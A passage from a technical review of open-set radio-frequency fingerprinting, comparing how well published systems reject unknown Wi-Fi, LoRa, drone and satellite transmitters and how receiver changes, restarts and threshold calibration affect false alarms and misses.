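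The study's summary doesn't define openness, and the number of unknown devices depends heavily on the definition. With ten known devices, an openness of 0.6 means about 105 unknown devices under the most common formula, 52 or 53 under the *SphOR* version, and 15 if openness is the share of all devices that are unknown. Missing 36% of the signals from 105 unknown devices would be much stronger evidence of a general weakness than missing 36% from 15.

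The summary also gives no false-alarm rate. A system that rejected 64% of all signals at random would have the same detection rate, so this figure alone can't show how well the system separates known from unknown devices.

The main results don't separate aircraft from the other sources. For aircraft alone, Wen and colleagues cite a 2021 thesis by Yan Ke, which used field recordings of the position messages that aircraft broadcast. Ke's system correctly identified about 95% of known aircraft and detected 93% of unknown ones. Its lower miss rate of 7% doesn't show how much a shortage of labels matters, because the two studies also used different data and methods.

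### Devices enrolled after training

A network owner may want to add authorised devices without retraining the classifier each time. In *HoRFFI*, Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on seven devices and then left it unchanged. To enrol another device, their system stores the features of 500 signals from that device. It compares each incoming signal with the 15 nearest stored examples and names the device, or rejects the signal if the distances are too large.

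This is difficult because a network that only has to distinguish seven devices can ignore details that would identify an eighth. To preserve more of those details, HoRFFI creates extra labels during training. It randomly blends the features of different signals, groups the results into clusters, and trains the network to keep signals in the same cluster close together.

In the LoRa test, the system had to identify 20 enrolled devices, seven of which had been in the training data, and reject ten unregistered ones. It correctly identified 87.5% of signals from the seven training devices and 82.1% from the 13 enrolled later. Another system, MLGPN, correctly identified 96.2% of signals from the training devices but only 50.1% from those enrolled later.

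HoRFFI is therefore almost nine percentage points less accurate on the training devices, and its main benefit is that it names later devices more accurately. It improves rejection less. Its AUROC was 0.823, compared with 0.784 for MLGPN and 0.794 for the other rival, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.030, so its advantage over the other rival is uncertain. Its equal error rate was high, at 25.7%.

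The Wi-Fi test had 11 enrolled and five unregistered devices. HoRFFI correctly identified 95.1% of signals from the training devices, about the same as MLGPN, but only 59.9% of signals from devices enrolled later. The equal error rate was 38.7%, far too high for a system that controls which devices may join a network.

Zeng and colleagues call these high-openness tests, mostly because there were few training devices. Only a third of the devices in both tests were unregistered. In a separate series, they raised openness on LoRa from 0.517 to 0.592 by training on fewer devices, but they enrolled every device in the test. The series therefore measures only how well enrolled devices are named and doesn't show what happens when many devices are unregistered.

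Ma and colleagues used an autoencoder that reconstructs the classifier's features instead of the signal itself, so it doesn't have to reproduce the whole message. Their system was also poor at rejecting LoRa devices, which suggests that this change isn't enough to make reconstruction error reliable.

Both LoRa systems also process the spectrogram in a way that could remove part of the fingerprint. They divide each column by the one before it:

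$$S_t = \frac{X_{t+1}}{X_t}$$

$X_t$ is the spectrum at time step $t$. The path through the air changes very little between neighbouring columns, so its effect cancels out, as does any constant filtering by the transmitter's hardware. The remaining signal should depend less on the device's location, but it may also lose some information about the device's identity.

### Unknown drone types

In July 2026, the company DroneShield announced RfAI-3, which it designed to identify both known and previously uncatalogued drone signals. The announcement is evidence of commercial demand for detecting new drones, but the summary in Military Embedded Systems, *Radio-frequency counter-drone engine detects uncataloged emissions*, gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate to show how well RfAI-3 performs.

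Gao and colleagues trained their system, Open-RFNet, on 20 classes, one of which was background noise, and withheld five. Only one of the withheld classes was a drone, the DJI Phantom 3, and the other four were remote-control transmitters. The result may therefore provide little evidence of how well the system detects new drones.

Open-RFNet identified 99.4% of known signals correctly when it could not reject any. With rejection enabled, this fell to 95.1%, the figure given in the paper's summary for closed-set recognition. The system missed 3.9% of unknown signals. The other published rates imply that it wrongly rejected about 4.8% of known signals, which accounts for nearly all of its errors on known sources.

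Other systems in the same test made different trade-offs:

| System | Known signals named correctly | Unknown signals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 96.5% | 91.3% |
| Open-RFNet | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| S3R | 90.9% | 99.2% |

Which method is best depends partly on how common unknown drones are. Suppose an operator receives 10,000 signals, of which 100 come from unknown sources. Open-RFNet would catch about five more of the 100 than ResNet but correctly name about 139 fewer known signals. S3R would catch about three more than Open-RFNet but correctly name about 422 fewer known signals. S3R also performed unevenly on known signals, correctly naming only 74% to 76% of those from three drone models.

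How the recordings were prepared mattered more than the choice between these systems. Drones transmit in bursts, so some parts of a recording contain only noise. When Gao and colleagues left those parts in, Open-RFNet rejected 65% of unknown signals. Removing them raised this to 96%, while accuracy on known signals hardly changed. Part of the reason may be that background noise was a known class. If the system labels a quiet part of an unknown drone's recording as background, this counts as a miss even though the label is reasonable.

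A rejection rule that works well with one network can also fail with another. A system called UIOS rejected 93.9% of unknown signals in this test, but when Gao and colleagues attached its rejection rule to their own network, the rule rejected none. They attribute this to differences in the networks and their training, since UIOS uses a special training loss that prepares its network to reject unknown signals.

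### Ten drones of the same model

*Open-Set UAV Signal Identification Using Learnable Embeddings and Energy-Based Inference* (2026) describes a harder task, telling apart ten DJI Phantom 4 RTK drones. They all transmitted the same stored images indoors, so a classifier couldn't distinguish them by what they sent. The researchers trained their system on four drones and treated the other six as unknown, with noise as strong as the signal.

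The system correctly named 94.0% of known signals and missed only 1.2% of unknown ones. But it wrongly rejected as unknown 22% of the signals from one known drone, which accounts for almost all its errors on the four known drones. That drone's operator would get a false alarm on more than one signal in five, although the average error rate for known signals is about one in 17. The researchers think this drone's features partly overlap with those of some unknown drones.

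The miss rate may be low partly because the system learned to recognise recordings as well as drones, as in Shulman's drone experiment. The researchers recorded each drone in four sessions and used signals from the same sessions for both training and testing.

### The results side by side

The table uses each study's headline results, and "not reported" means the figure is not among them. Both error rates for Zeng and colleagues are the equal error rate.

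| Study | Sources | Known / unknown | Closed-set accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Wi-Fi devices | 8 / 2 | not reported | not reported; at most 26% | not reported; at most 6% |
| Wen and colleagues | Wi-Fi devices | 8 / 8 | not reported | not reported; at most 32% | not reported; at most 32% |
| Mohammed and colleagues | Wi-Fi devices, aircraft, testbed radios | not reported | 89.9% | 36.0% | not reported |
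| Zeng and colleagues | LoRa devices | 20 / 10 | 84.0% | 25.7% | 25.7% |
| Zeng and colleagues | Wi-Fi devices | 11 / 5 | 82.3% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| Ma and colleagues | LoRa devices | 10 / 5 | 91.1% | not reported; AUROC above 0.72 | not reported |
| Gao and colleagues | Drone and controller types | 20 / 5 | 99.4% | 3.9% | about 4.8% |
| *Open-Set UAV Signal Identification Using Learnable Embeddings and Energy-Based Inference* | Drones of one model | 4 / 6 | 97.3% | 1.2% | about 6% |

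### More unknown devices

In the test with identical drones, the AUROC of every method fell as the researchers added unknown drones, though the best method still reached 0.966 with six. A larger number of unknown drones doesn't by itself lower the AUROC, which stays the same if the additional drones are as easy to detect as the earlier ones. The drones that the researchers added later were probably more similar to the known ones.

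The more unknown devices there are, the more likely it is that at least one closely resembles a known device. If 5% of new devices resemble a known one this closely, the chance of meeting at least one of them is 23% among five new devices and 92% among 50. The highest miss rate for any single device can therefore rise while the average stays the same. For a network that controls access, the highest rate may matter more than the average, because a single device that consistently passes as an authorised one is enough for a break-in.

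### Fewer training examples

Zeng and colleagues tested how naming accuracy changes with fewer training devices or fewer recordings of each. When they reduced the number of training devices from seven to five, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 71.6% on LoRa and from 73.4% to 62.9% on Wi-Fi. Reducing the stored LoRa signals per device from 500 to 100 had a larger effect, lowering accuracy from 76.1% to 48.3%.

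These figures cover only naming, but having fewer stored examples probably makes rejection worse too. A genuine signal will usually be farther from its 15 nearest neighbours and so look less familiar. The operator then has to either accept more false alarms or raise the threshold and miss more unknown devices. Hanna and colleagues' best design detected unknown transmitters better when it was trained on more authorised ones.

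The 36% miss rate reported by Mohammed and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, but it covers only the hardest setting, so it doesn't show how detection changes as labels become scarcer.

### More similar devices

Unknown devices should be harder to detect if they are the same model as the known ones. In the two drone studies, the miss rate was lower for identical drones (1.2%) than for different types (3.9%), but this doesn't show that similar devices are easier to detect, because the studies used different recordings, thresholds and numbers of known classes. The system tested on identical drones had only four known drones with which to confuse a new one, while the other had 20 known classes.

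Results within each study are more informative. Open-RFNet missed 10% of signals from one controller, the VBar, but only 1.2% from another, the Skydroid T10, even though the known classes included a close relative of the T10, the Skydroid T12. Similar product names are therefore a poor guide to which devices a network will confuse, and engineers have to measure how much the devices' signals overlap.

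### Why an average would be misleading

The miss rates in the table aren't directly comparable, because some systems recognise drone types and others recognise individual devices, and the researchers set their thresholds in different ways. Averaging a miss rate of 4% at 5% false alarms with one of 26% at 26% false alarms wouldn't give the error rate of any real system, because each comes from a different system with its own threshold.

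Results also differ with signal strength and between simulated and real signals. *A Radio Frequency Fingerprint Open-set Identification Method* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.81 on simulated Wi-Fi signals when the noise was about three times as strong as the signal. Ma and colleagues got an AUROC of just over 0.72 on real LoRa recordings whose signals were 100 to 1,000 times as strong as the noise. The simulated test looks easier despite much worse reception, perhaps because a simulation contains only the disturbances its designers included. Noise still affected how well the system named devices in the simulation, where accuracy averaged only 65.3% across all signal levels.

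Most of the tests also had very few unknown devices. Even if a system rejects all five randomly chosen unknown devices in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of unknown devices it would miss is 45%. Combining the studies wouldn't solve this problem, because each tested a different system on a different kind of device.

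## When the receiver, the place or the date changes

If an operator replaces the receiver, moves it to another building or runs the system for a few weeks, signals from known sources may resemble the training data less than they did in testing. The old threshold may then no longer separate known sources from unknown ones.

### How a known source becomes unfamiliar

A received signal carries the effects of the transmitter's flaws, the path and the receiver's hardware. *On a General Theoretical Framework for Radio Frequency Fingerprint-Based Authentication* (2026) adds the receiver's software, because steps such as gain control, filtering and equalisation also affect the features a classifier uses.

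Receivers have the same kinds of flaws as transmitters. *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels* (2026) models distortion in the receiver's amplifier, unequal processing of I and Q, and the difference in frequency between the transmitter's oscillator and the receiver's. If device A transmits 2,000 hertz too high and the receiver's oscillator runs 500 hertz too high, the receiver measures an offset of 1,500 hertz. A replacement receiver whose oscillator runs 700 hertz too low measures 2,700 hertz for the same device. If a rogue device transmits 800 hertz too high, the new receiver measures 1,500 hertz, the value on file for A. A system that relied on this measurement would reject A and admit the rogue under A's name.

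An engineer can measure a receiver's frequency error and subtract it. Distortion from the receiver's amplifier is harder to remove because it depends on the incoming signal, which the transmitter has already distorted.

Made-up scores can illustrate the effect on a threshold. At the original receiver, known devices have an average unfamiliarity score of 2 and unknown devices an average of 4, both with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 0.6. A new receiver raises the average for known devices to 3.

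| Situation | Known average | Unknown average | Threshold | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original receiver | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5% | 5% |
| New receiver, old threshold | 3 | 4 | 3 | 50% | 5% |
| New receiver, looser threshold | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5% | 50% |
| New receiver, both groups shift | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5% | 5% |

In the second and third rows, the AUROC has fallen from 0.99 to 0.88, so changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. In the last row, the unknown devices have shifted just as far, and a new threshold solves the problem completely. The operator can't tell which case applies from the known devices alone. The second row resembles the last day of Hanna and colleagues' Wi-Fi test, when only false alarms rose sharply.

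### Restarting a radio

Researchers noticed early on that classifiers trained on one day did badly on another, and most blamed changes in the signal's path. AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (*The Day-After-Tomorrow*, 2023) tested that explanation by sending signals through a cable instead of over the air. They used six software-defined radios as transmitters and a seventh as the receiver. They made 13 rounds of recordings over three days, switching the transmitter and receiver off and on after each recording.

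When a network was trained on raw I/Q samples from some rounds and tested on another, it correctly identified only about 30% to 60% of the signals on average, compared with 17% for guessing. The researchers then recorded each transmitter for three days without a restart. When they trained the network on some parts of these recordings and tested it on others, it correctly identified about 99% of the signals.

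AlHazbi and colleagues conclude that restarting the radios accounts for much of the drop that others had attributed to the path. Their first experiment supports this well, since a cable has almost no echoes. The near-perfect second result is weaker evidence about the hardware because it rests on one recording per transmitter. The network may have recognised some state that each radio entered at start-up and kept for three days. The researchers also restarted the transmitter and the receiver together, so either could have caused the change.

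The same group later looked for the cause. *Shifting Signatures* (Irfan, Oligeri and Sciancalepore, 2025) reports that reloading a radio's firmware also changes the fingerprint. *Beyond Static Signatures* (Oligeri and Sciancalepore, 2026) analyses the effect of reloading the configuration of a programmable chip in the transmitter and the receiver. These are all software-defined radios, and ordinary Wi-Fi or radar hardware may be more stable. The finding still challenges the common assumption that the hardware's distortion is fixed. Abdul Razak and colleagues, who tested ships' transponders at least ten days after enrolment, make this assumption and let only the path, the message and the noise vary.

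AlHazbi and colleagues improved accuracy by turning the input samples into pictures, using grid counts much like those of Krasnov and colleagues. With five rounds of training data over the cable, accuracy rose from about 35% to more than 90%. Over the air, across four days, it rose from about 45% to 85%. Each picture needs 100,000 samples, which took about a fifth of a second of continuous transmission in these recordings, far longer than a single Wi-Fi packet.

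### A month of satellite signals

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test in *IriSig-Spoof*. From a rooftop in Xi'an, China, they recorded 5.17 million messages over 32 days from all 66 operational satellites of Iridium, a satellite communications network. They trained a network on the first seven days and tested it, unchanged, on each of the other 25.

With raw samples, the network identified the satellite correctly for 90.81% of messages on average. When the researchers normalised the signal's strength and corrected its frequency and phase beforehand, accuracy rose to 97.75%, and the best and worst days differed by only 0.41 percentage points. A third version kept these corrections, but also added artificial variations to the training signals and trained the network to ignore recording conditions. Its accuracy was lower, at 95.12%.

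Accuracy dropped when the test moved beyond the training week, but with the best version it then barely changed. Testing on a new day apparently mattered more than how many days had passed since training. Satellites may be an unusually favourable case. They pass over the antenna at many angles, so a week of training already covers many paths, and the antenna and receiver stayed the same all month.

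For the open-set test, Guo and colleagues trained on the first four days and used the fifth day's satellite signals as the known test set. The unknown source was a software-defined radio that sent imitation Iridium messages from 25 and 50 metres away. They set each threshold to reject 5% of genuine signals held back from training. On the fifth day, the thresholds rejected 5.4% to 5.6% of genuine signals, so the one-day change had little effect on the rejection rate.

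| Unfamiliarity score | AUROC | Imitations missed | Satellite signals accepted and named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest satellite's average | 0.9715 | 14.2% | 93.4% |
| Softmax, including the gap between the top two | 0.9673 | 16.8% | 93.6% |
| Distance from the nearest of four centres per satellite | 0.9573 | 22.2% | 93.3% |
| Distance from ten nearest neighbours | 0.9552 | 26.0% | 93.3% |

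Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that a system can reject unknown sources well without naming known ones reliably. The two abilities are separate, but the difference in naming here is tiny. With softmax instead of the first score, the system correctly names two or three more of every 1,000 satellite signals but also accepts 26 more of every 1,000 imitations. The first score is the better choice unless imitations are rare or harmless.

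The unknown source was probably easier to detect than a new satellite would be. Its signals travelled a short distance along the ground, and Guo and colleagues cite an earlier system, FadePrint, that distinguished satellite links from ground links by how the signal fades. They trained their own system on all 66 satellites, so the AUROC of 0.97 measures how well it detects one ground transmitter.

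### The same transmitter in another place

Guo and colleagues also trained detectors on both satellite signals and imitations. The satellite signals came from the rooftop recordings, and the imitations came from the same radio in an office, an atrium and outdoors. The imitating radio and the receiver stayed the same, so only the place changed.

A detector trained on imitations from one spot in the office, with a clear line of sight, was nearly perfect when tested there. A detector trained on imitations from the office both with and without a clear line of sight was also nearly perfect in those settings. Several AUROCs fell below 0.5 outdoors and in some unfamiliar settings with obstacles, which means the detectors tended to rate imitations as more genuine than real satellite signals. In those cases, a stricter threshold would mostly reject real satellite signals.

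Such a reversal can happen if the detector learns a property of the place. Suppose imitations in the office are stronger than satellite signals, and the detector learns to treat strong signals as fake. If an obstacle then makes the imitations weaker than the satellite signals, the detector will mistake them for real ones. Guo and colleagues suspect that the detector relied on signal strength, obstruction and echoes in this way. Correcting the signal's strength, frequency and phase beforehand didn't prevent the problem, so strength alone can't explain it.

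Adding imitations from the office corridor to the training data, without increasing its total size, gave high AUROCs in all the remaining settings. The researchers attribute this to the greater variety. But they added the settings in a fixed order, so the improvement may have come from something particular to the corridor, and an engineer can't assume that any three settings would be enough.

The open-set system trained only on satellites was much more consistent, with AUROCs between 0.967 and 0.971 in all eight settings. Its training data contained no imitations, so it couldn't learn where they came from. But with its threshold set to allow only 1% false alarms, it missed between 41% and 48% of imitations. The 50-metre outdoor setting had both the highest AUROC and the highest miss rate.

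### A different receiver

Changing the receiver often harms recognition more than waiting a few days does, because it alters every signal at once. Wang (2026), in *Information Bottleneck-Driven Cross-Receiver RF Fingerprinting for Physical-Layer Security*, calls changing receivers a persistent challenge and notes that existing remedies typically assume access to data from the new receiver.

Yao and colleagues used the WiSig recordings of Wi-Fi devices to measure how a change of receiver affects open-set recognition. They trained on 37 known devices at one receiver and tested at another, with 77 unknown devices included in the test. Their method needs the original training data and 740 labelled recordings from the new receiver, 20 for each known device.

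The network learns to identify devices from recordings made by both receivers, and to produce similar features for a device's signals whichever receiver recorded them. A second, smaller network is trained to predict which receiver made a recording, and the main network learns features that make this prediction difficult. The method also penalises predictions that change sharply when the signal changes slightly.

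The table compares results on the original receiver and the new one. Every system adapted using the same 740 recordings, so the results do not show how much performance drops without adaptation. Miss rates are measured at a 10% false alarm rate on each receiver.

| System | Named correctly, original / new | AUROC, original / new | Missed, original / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMax | 89% / 77% | 0.913 / 0.833 | 26% / 76% |
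| PCPD | 57% / 44% | 0.818 / 0.856 | 39% / 46% |
| FTAN | 94% / 89% | 0.936 / 0.907 | 15% / 30% |
| DANN with Weibull | 93% / 90% | 0.919 / 0.891 | 21% / 30% |
| MeDAE | 95% / 84% | 0.981 / 0.952 | 3% / 10% |
| Yao and colleagues | 94% / 91% | 0.979 / 0.969 | 3% / 5% |

This is better evidence than the satellite test that one method can be better than another at naming known devices but worse at rejecting unknown ones. DANN with Weibull, which also keeps the receiver's identity out of its features, names 90% of known signals correctly at the new receiver but accepts 30% of unknown ones as known. MeDAE, which is based on an autoencoder, names fewer known signals correctly but accepts only 10% of unknown ones. An engineer who checked only the naming of known devices after changing the receiver would choose DANN with Weibull, although MeDAE is better at keeping out rogue devices.

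An operator may also want to keep the old threshold. Yao and colleagues set a threshold that rejected 20% of known signals at the original receiver and applied it at the new one. Their full method then missed only 0.75% of unknown signals but rejected 25% of known ones. A version without the last two training steps rejected 38% of known signals.

The headline result comes from the best of the ten receiver pairs that Yao and colleagues tried. At a 10% false alarm rate, the miss rate averaged 12.8% across the ten pairs and reached 28.2% on the hardest. The best and hardest pairs had the same original receiver, so changing only the new receiver raised the miss rate sixfold. In a simulation of LoRa devices, changing the receiver raised the average miss rate from 2.5% to 12.9%.

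Changing the transmission frequency can cause a similar failure. *What Does an RF Fingerprint Identify?* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Gutierrez del Arroyo, Borghetti and Temple in which a classifier trained on one frequency channel performed almost at chance on a distant one. Performance recovered only when the training data covered several channels. This matters for Bluetooth Low Energy because its devices normally hop among 37 data channels.

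Separating all these causes requires recordings made for that purpose. *Dataset and Experimental Testbed for Deep Learning-Based Bluetooth Device Fingerprinting* (Albousayri and Hamdaoui, 2026) describes recordings of 31 identical Bluetooth boards, made with two receivers, through the air and over a cable, on different days and channels. In most of the 16 setups, recording began at least six minutes after the boards were switched on, because they were still warming up before then. An engineer can therefore compare the two receivers over a cable without also changing the path or the temperature.

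### Where the software takes the signal

Even with the same receiver, results depend on where in the processing chain the classifier takes the signal. Oligeri, Sciancalepore and colleagues took it from five points in a receiver for a simple type of digital signal. *What Does an RF Fingerprint Identify?* reports that the rates at which the system accepted the right and the wrong devices changed from point to point.

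A communications receiver is designed to remove the flaws that a fingerprinting system relies on. It corrects the frequency, filters the signal and keeps adjusting the phase until the message is readable. Guo and colleagues therefore modified their satellite receiver to save the samples before most of these steps.

Saving samples early in the receiver's processing isn't always better, though. Their network did best when they applied some corrections to the saved samples, which raised its accuracy on later days by seven percentage points. The early samples evidently contained some effects of the changing conditions as well as the fingerprint. Saving early still lets the engineer try different corrections afterwards. A software update that moves the point where samples are saved, or changes a filter, can have the same effect as a new receiver, so the engineer should repeat the open-set test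 after such an update.

### Adapting to the new conditions

Adaptation uses recordings from the new conditions to adjust the system. It is attractive when the operator has many new recordings but doesn't know which device each one came from. Unknown sources can also do the most harm in this situation.

The simplest version shifts all the scores so that their average matches the old average for known devices. In the earlier example, known devices average 3 at the new receiver and unknown devices average 4. If all the new recordings come from known devices, the scores move down by 1, and the old threshold of 3 gives 5% false alarms and 50% misses. If 30% of the recordings come from unknown devices, the overall average is 3.3 and the scores move down by 1.3. False alarms then fall to about 1.5% but misses rise to 69%, so an operator who sees only the false alarms would think the larger shift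 works better.

Methods that adjust the features can fail in the same way. If a method makes everything from the new receiver resemble the old known signals, it does the same to signals from unknown devices. Yao and colleagues warn that careless adaptation can move rogue devices into regions where the classifier is highly confident. A system that trains on its own confident guesses can make the problem worse, because once it labels a rogue device as a known one, it learns the rogue's signals as examples of the known device.

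Yao and colleagues avoid this by using only labelled recordings of known devices. None of the systems they compared received signals from unknown devices during adaptation, so the miss rates don't reflect the effect of such contamination. Even without it, 36% of the unknown signals fell inside the area occupied by at least one known device. When the last two training steps were left out, the figure was 69%.

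When Yao and colleagues added only the step that hides the receiver's identity from the features, the miss rate at 10% false alarms fell only from 23.6% to 22.8%. The penalty on sharply changing predictions brought it down to 16.3%. The full method reached 4.7%, but it also used different weights for the parts of the training loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate each part's contribution.

### Training on more varied recordings

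An engineer can instead include many places, days and receivers in the training data, which makes the network less likely to rely on any one of them. This suits equipment that moves often, because the system needs no data from the new conditions. The approach worked for the satellite imitations, and Hanna and colleagues reduced false alarms by recording authorised Wi-Fi transmitters on more days. In the restart experiment, however, extra rounds of recordings improved the network that used pictures but not the one that used raw samples.

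The radar recordings by White and colleagues may offer an efficient way to add variety to training data. Their software can match the four receiver channels' versions of each pulse by arrival time, so a network could learn the features those versions share, which can't come from any one channel's hardware.

Wrong labels are the main danger when unknown sources get into this data. If a rogue device's recordings carry a known device's name, the network learns the rogue's fingerprint as another variation of the known device's and becomes more likely to accept the rogue. This could happen with the satellite data, because Guo and colleagues label each recording with the satellite identifier in the message. They assume that an attacker can put any identifier in an imitation. Their own imitations used one that no working satellite has, but a real attacker near the antenna could use a genuine one,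 and the collection software would file the imitation under that satellite.

Artificial variations avoid this problem because the engineer can generate them from recordings whose source is certain. But the engineer can still choose the wrong variations. The satellite network trained with artificial variations was less accurate on later days than the one that used only signal correction.

### Enrolling the sources again

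Re-enrolment means recording every known source again under the new conditions and replacing its stored features. It is the most direct remedy for an operator who owns the devices and can verify each one, for example by connecting it to the receiver with a cable. A cable doesn't reproduce the path through the air, so the operator also needs recordings from the place of use. If restarting a device changes its fingerprint, the recordings should cover several restarts.

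A network that learned the old receiver's quirks may not produce useful features at the new one, and in that case storing new examples won't be enough. In Zeng and colleagues' Wi-Fi work, an unchanged network correctly named only about 60% of signals from devices enrolled later, which shows how much accuracy depends on features that transfer.

The harm done by a few wrongly enrolled signals depends on the score the system uses. Zeng and colleagues' system stores 500 signals for a device and compares each new signal with its 15 nearest neighbours. If 15 of the stored signals came from a rogue, they could be the 15 nearest neighbours of the rogue's later signals, which could then pass as the known device's. A system that stores only the average of the 500 would be safer, because 15 rogue signals would move that average only 3% of the way towards the rogue.

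Many radars, ships and satellites belong to someone else, so the operator can't bring them in for a new recording. The old system's decisions are a poor substitute for verified labels because they are least reliable just after conditions change. Independent evidence, such as a satellite's predicted position at the time of the message, is better. Recordings without such evidence shouldn't replace the stored ones.

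## Setting the alarm threshold and handling rejected inputs

After choosing an unfamiliarity score, an engineer still has to set a threshold. They can control the false-alarm rate using only signals from known sources, but they can't use those signals to determine how many unknown sources the system will catch.

### Calibrating on known signals

The engineer first sets aside some signals from known sources as calibration data. In one test on ships' transponders, Abdul Razak and colleagues used 65% of each enrolled ship's signals for training, 10% for choosing the best version of the network, 10% for calibration and 15% for testing.

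Training signals are unsuitable for calibrating the threshold because they score as more familiar than new signals from the same sources. Nearest-neighbour scores are an extreme case, since the closest stored match for a training signal is the signal itself, at a distance of zero. A threshold based on training signals' scores would be too low and cause more false alarms than the engineer intended.

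Next, the engineer chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and scores the $n$ calibration signals. The threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these scores, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. With 999 calibration signals and a tolerable rate of 5%, $k$ is 950, so 49 calibration signals score above the threshold.

This rule guarantees an average false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ if new known signals are exchangeable with the calibration signals, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. A new signal's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when ranked with the 999 calibration scores. It causes a false alarm only if it takes one of the top 50, which happens 5% of the time. The argument works for any distribution of scores, as long as there are no ties, and statisticians use it more generally in a method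 called conformal prediction.

The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, and any one set may be unrepresentative. If the signals are independent, 95% of calibration sets with 999 signals give a true false-alarm rate between about 3.7% and 6.4%. With 99 signals, the range is about 1.7% to 10%. An engineer also needs more data to guarantee a lower rate, with at least 99 calibration signals for 1% and at least 999 for 0.1%.

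Exchangeability is easily lost. In the ship study, scores ranked as predicted when the test and calibration signals came from the same hours, but not when the test signals came at least half an hour after enrolment. Changing the receiver can also break exchangeability, as in Yao and colleagues' test. After such a change, the engineer has to reset the threshold using new signals from known sources.

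### No guarantee for detection

The calibration data contain no signals from unknown sources, so the engineer can't use them to derive a detection rate. If an unknown transmitter's signals score much like those of known transmitters, a threshold that falsely rejects 5% of known signals will catch only about 5% of the unknown ones.

A comparison by Hazan, Paryanti and Shlezinger (2026), in *From Identification to Discovery*, shows how much the choice of threshold matters. They tested several systems on 1,000 signals from ten enrolled LoRa devices and 500 signals from five unknown ones:

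| System | AUROC | Known signals rejected (of 1,000) | Unknown signals rejected (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazan and colleagues | 0.995 | 41 | 490 |
| ART | 0.944 | 172 | 496 |
| GCD | 0.942 | 0 | 145 |
| OpenNCD | 0.795 | 0 | 207 |

ART and GCD have almost the same AUROC, but ART missed four unknown signals and GCD missed 355. GCD also caught fewer than OpenNCD, which has a much lower AUROC. In a similar test on Wi-Fi devices, GCD's AUROC rounded to 1.0000, but it missed 15 of 175 unknown signals. It rejected none of the known ones, so a lower threshold would have caught nearly all of the 15 while rejecting almost no known signals.

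Testing on held-out sources gives an estimate of the detection rate, but only for unknown sources that resemble them.

### One threshold or one per source

A system can use one threshold for all known sources or a separate one for each. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* reports that a single threshold is the usual choice because it is easier to tune. *Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Method Based on Multi-Task Prototype Learning* describes a single-threshold system for radio devices. The system pools the distances of all known signals from their devices' reference points and fits one distribution to the largest distances.

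An engineer can set a separate threshold for each source without tuning each one individually, by choosing one percentile and applying it to each source's own scores. *Cross-channel Specific Emitter Identification and Verification via Signal Envelope* (2026) describes a system that stores the distances of each device's signals from that device's average, so an operator can change the percentile later without rebuilding the library. However, the stored distances come from training signals, so a 95th-percentile threshold doesn't guarantee 5% false alarms.

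According to *RF eigenfingerprints, an Efficient RF Fingerprinting Method in IoT Context*, separate thresholds are preferable when some devices' signals are much noisier than others'. In an invented example to show why, device A has a clean signal, with scores averaging 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and device B has a noisy one, with scores averaging 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Both send the same number of signals, and all scores follow bell curves. An unknown device resembling A has scores averaging 2, and another resembling B has scores averaging 3, each with the same standard deviation as the device it resembles.

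| | One threshold (2.64) | Separate thresholds (1.49 for A, 2.82 for B) |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, device A | 0% | 5% |
| False alarms, device B | 10% | 5% |
| Detection, unknown device resembling A | 2% | 95% |
| Detection, unknown device resembling B | 76% | 64% |

A single threshold and separate thresholds both give 5% false alarms overall. With a single threshold, all the false alarms come from B's signals, and an intruder that resembles A is almost always accepted. Separate thresholds solve both problems but catch fewer signals from the intruder that resembles B.

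Evidence from real radars is less clear. Xu and colleagues' system, which uses a separate range of acceptable scores for each radar, missed far fewer of the unknown radar's pulses than a softmax classifier with one fixed threshold. But the two systems also differed in their features and training. At 15,800 megahertz, the extra training penalties seem to account for about 17 of the 25 percentage points between their detection rates, leaving about 8 for the separate ranges and all the other differences combined. The comparison without penalties also omits how many known pulses the system named correctly.

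Separate thresholds also require more data, because each source needs enough calibration signals of its own. Hazan and colleagues' Wi-Fi test had only 15 evaluation signals per enrolled device. With 15 calibration signals, the lowest false-alarm rate an engineer could guarantee for a device is one in 16, or about 6%. If signals are this scarce, a single threshold based on all the devices together may be the only practical way to reach a 1% false-alarm rate, though some devices will then have more false alarms than others.

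### How many alarms are real

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs a day, of which 100 come from unknown sources. With a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, it raises 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 15% of its alarms are real. Raising the threshold might lower the detection rate to 60% and the false-alarm rate to 1%. The system would then raise 60 true alarms and 99 false ones, so 38% would be real.

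In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs comes from unknown sources, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

This share depends heavily on how common unknown sources are:

| Inputs from unknown sources | Real alarms at 90% detection, 5% false alarms | Real alarms at 60% detection, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
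| 0.1% | 2% | 6% |
| 1% | 15% | 38% |
| 10% | 67% | 87% |

In the example with 1% unknown inputs, the lower threshold catches 30 more unknown inputs a day but adds 396 false alarms, or about 13 for each extra catch. The lower threshold is better if missing one unknown input does more harm than 13 false alarms. This may be true if an intruder could do serious damage and a false alarm only makes a device resend its packet. The higher threshold is better if each alarm takes up an analyst's time or cuts off a legitimate user.

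When staff time is limited, the higher threshold can also help analysts find more unknown inputs. If they can check only 200 alarms a day and pick them at random from the 585 at the lower threshold, they will find about 31 unknown inputs. At the higher threshold, they can check all 159 alarms and find 60. They could also keep the lower threshold and check the alarms with the highest scores first, which would start with the same 159.

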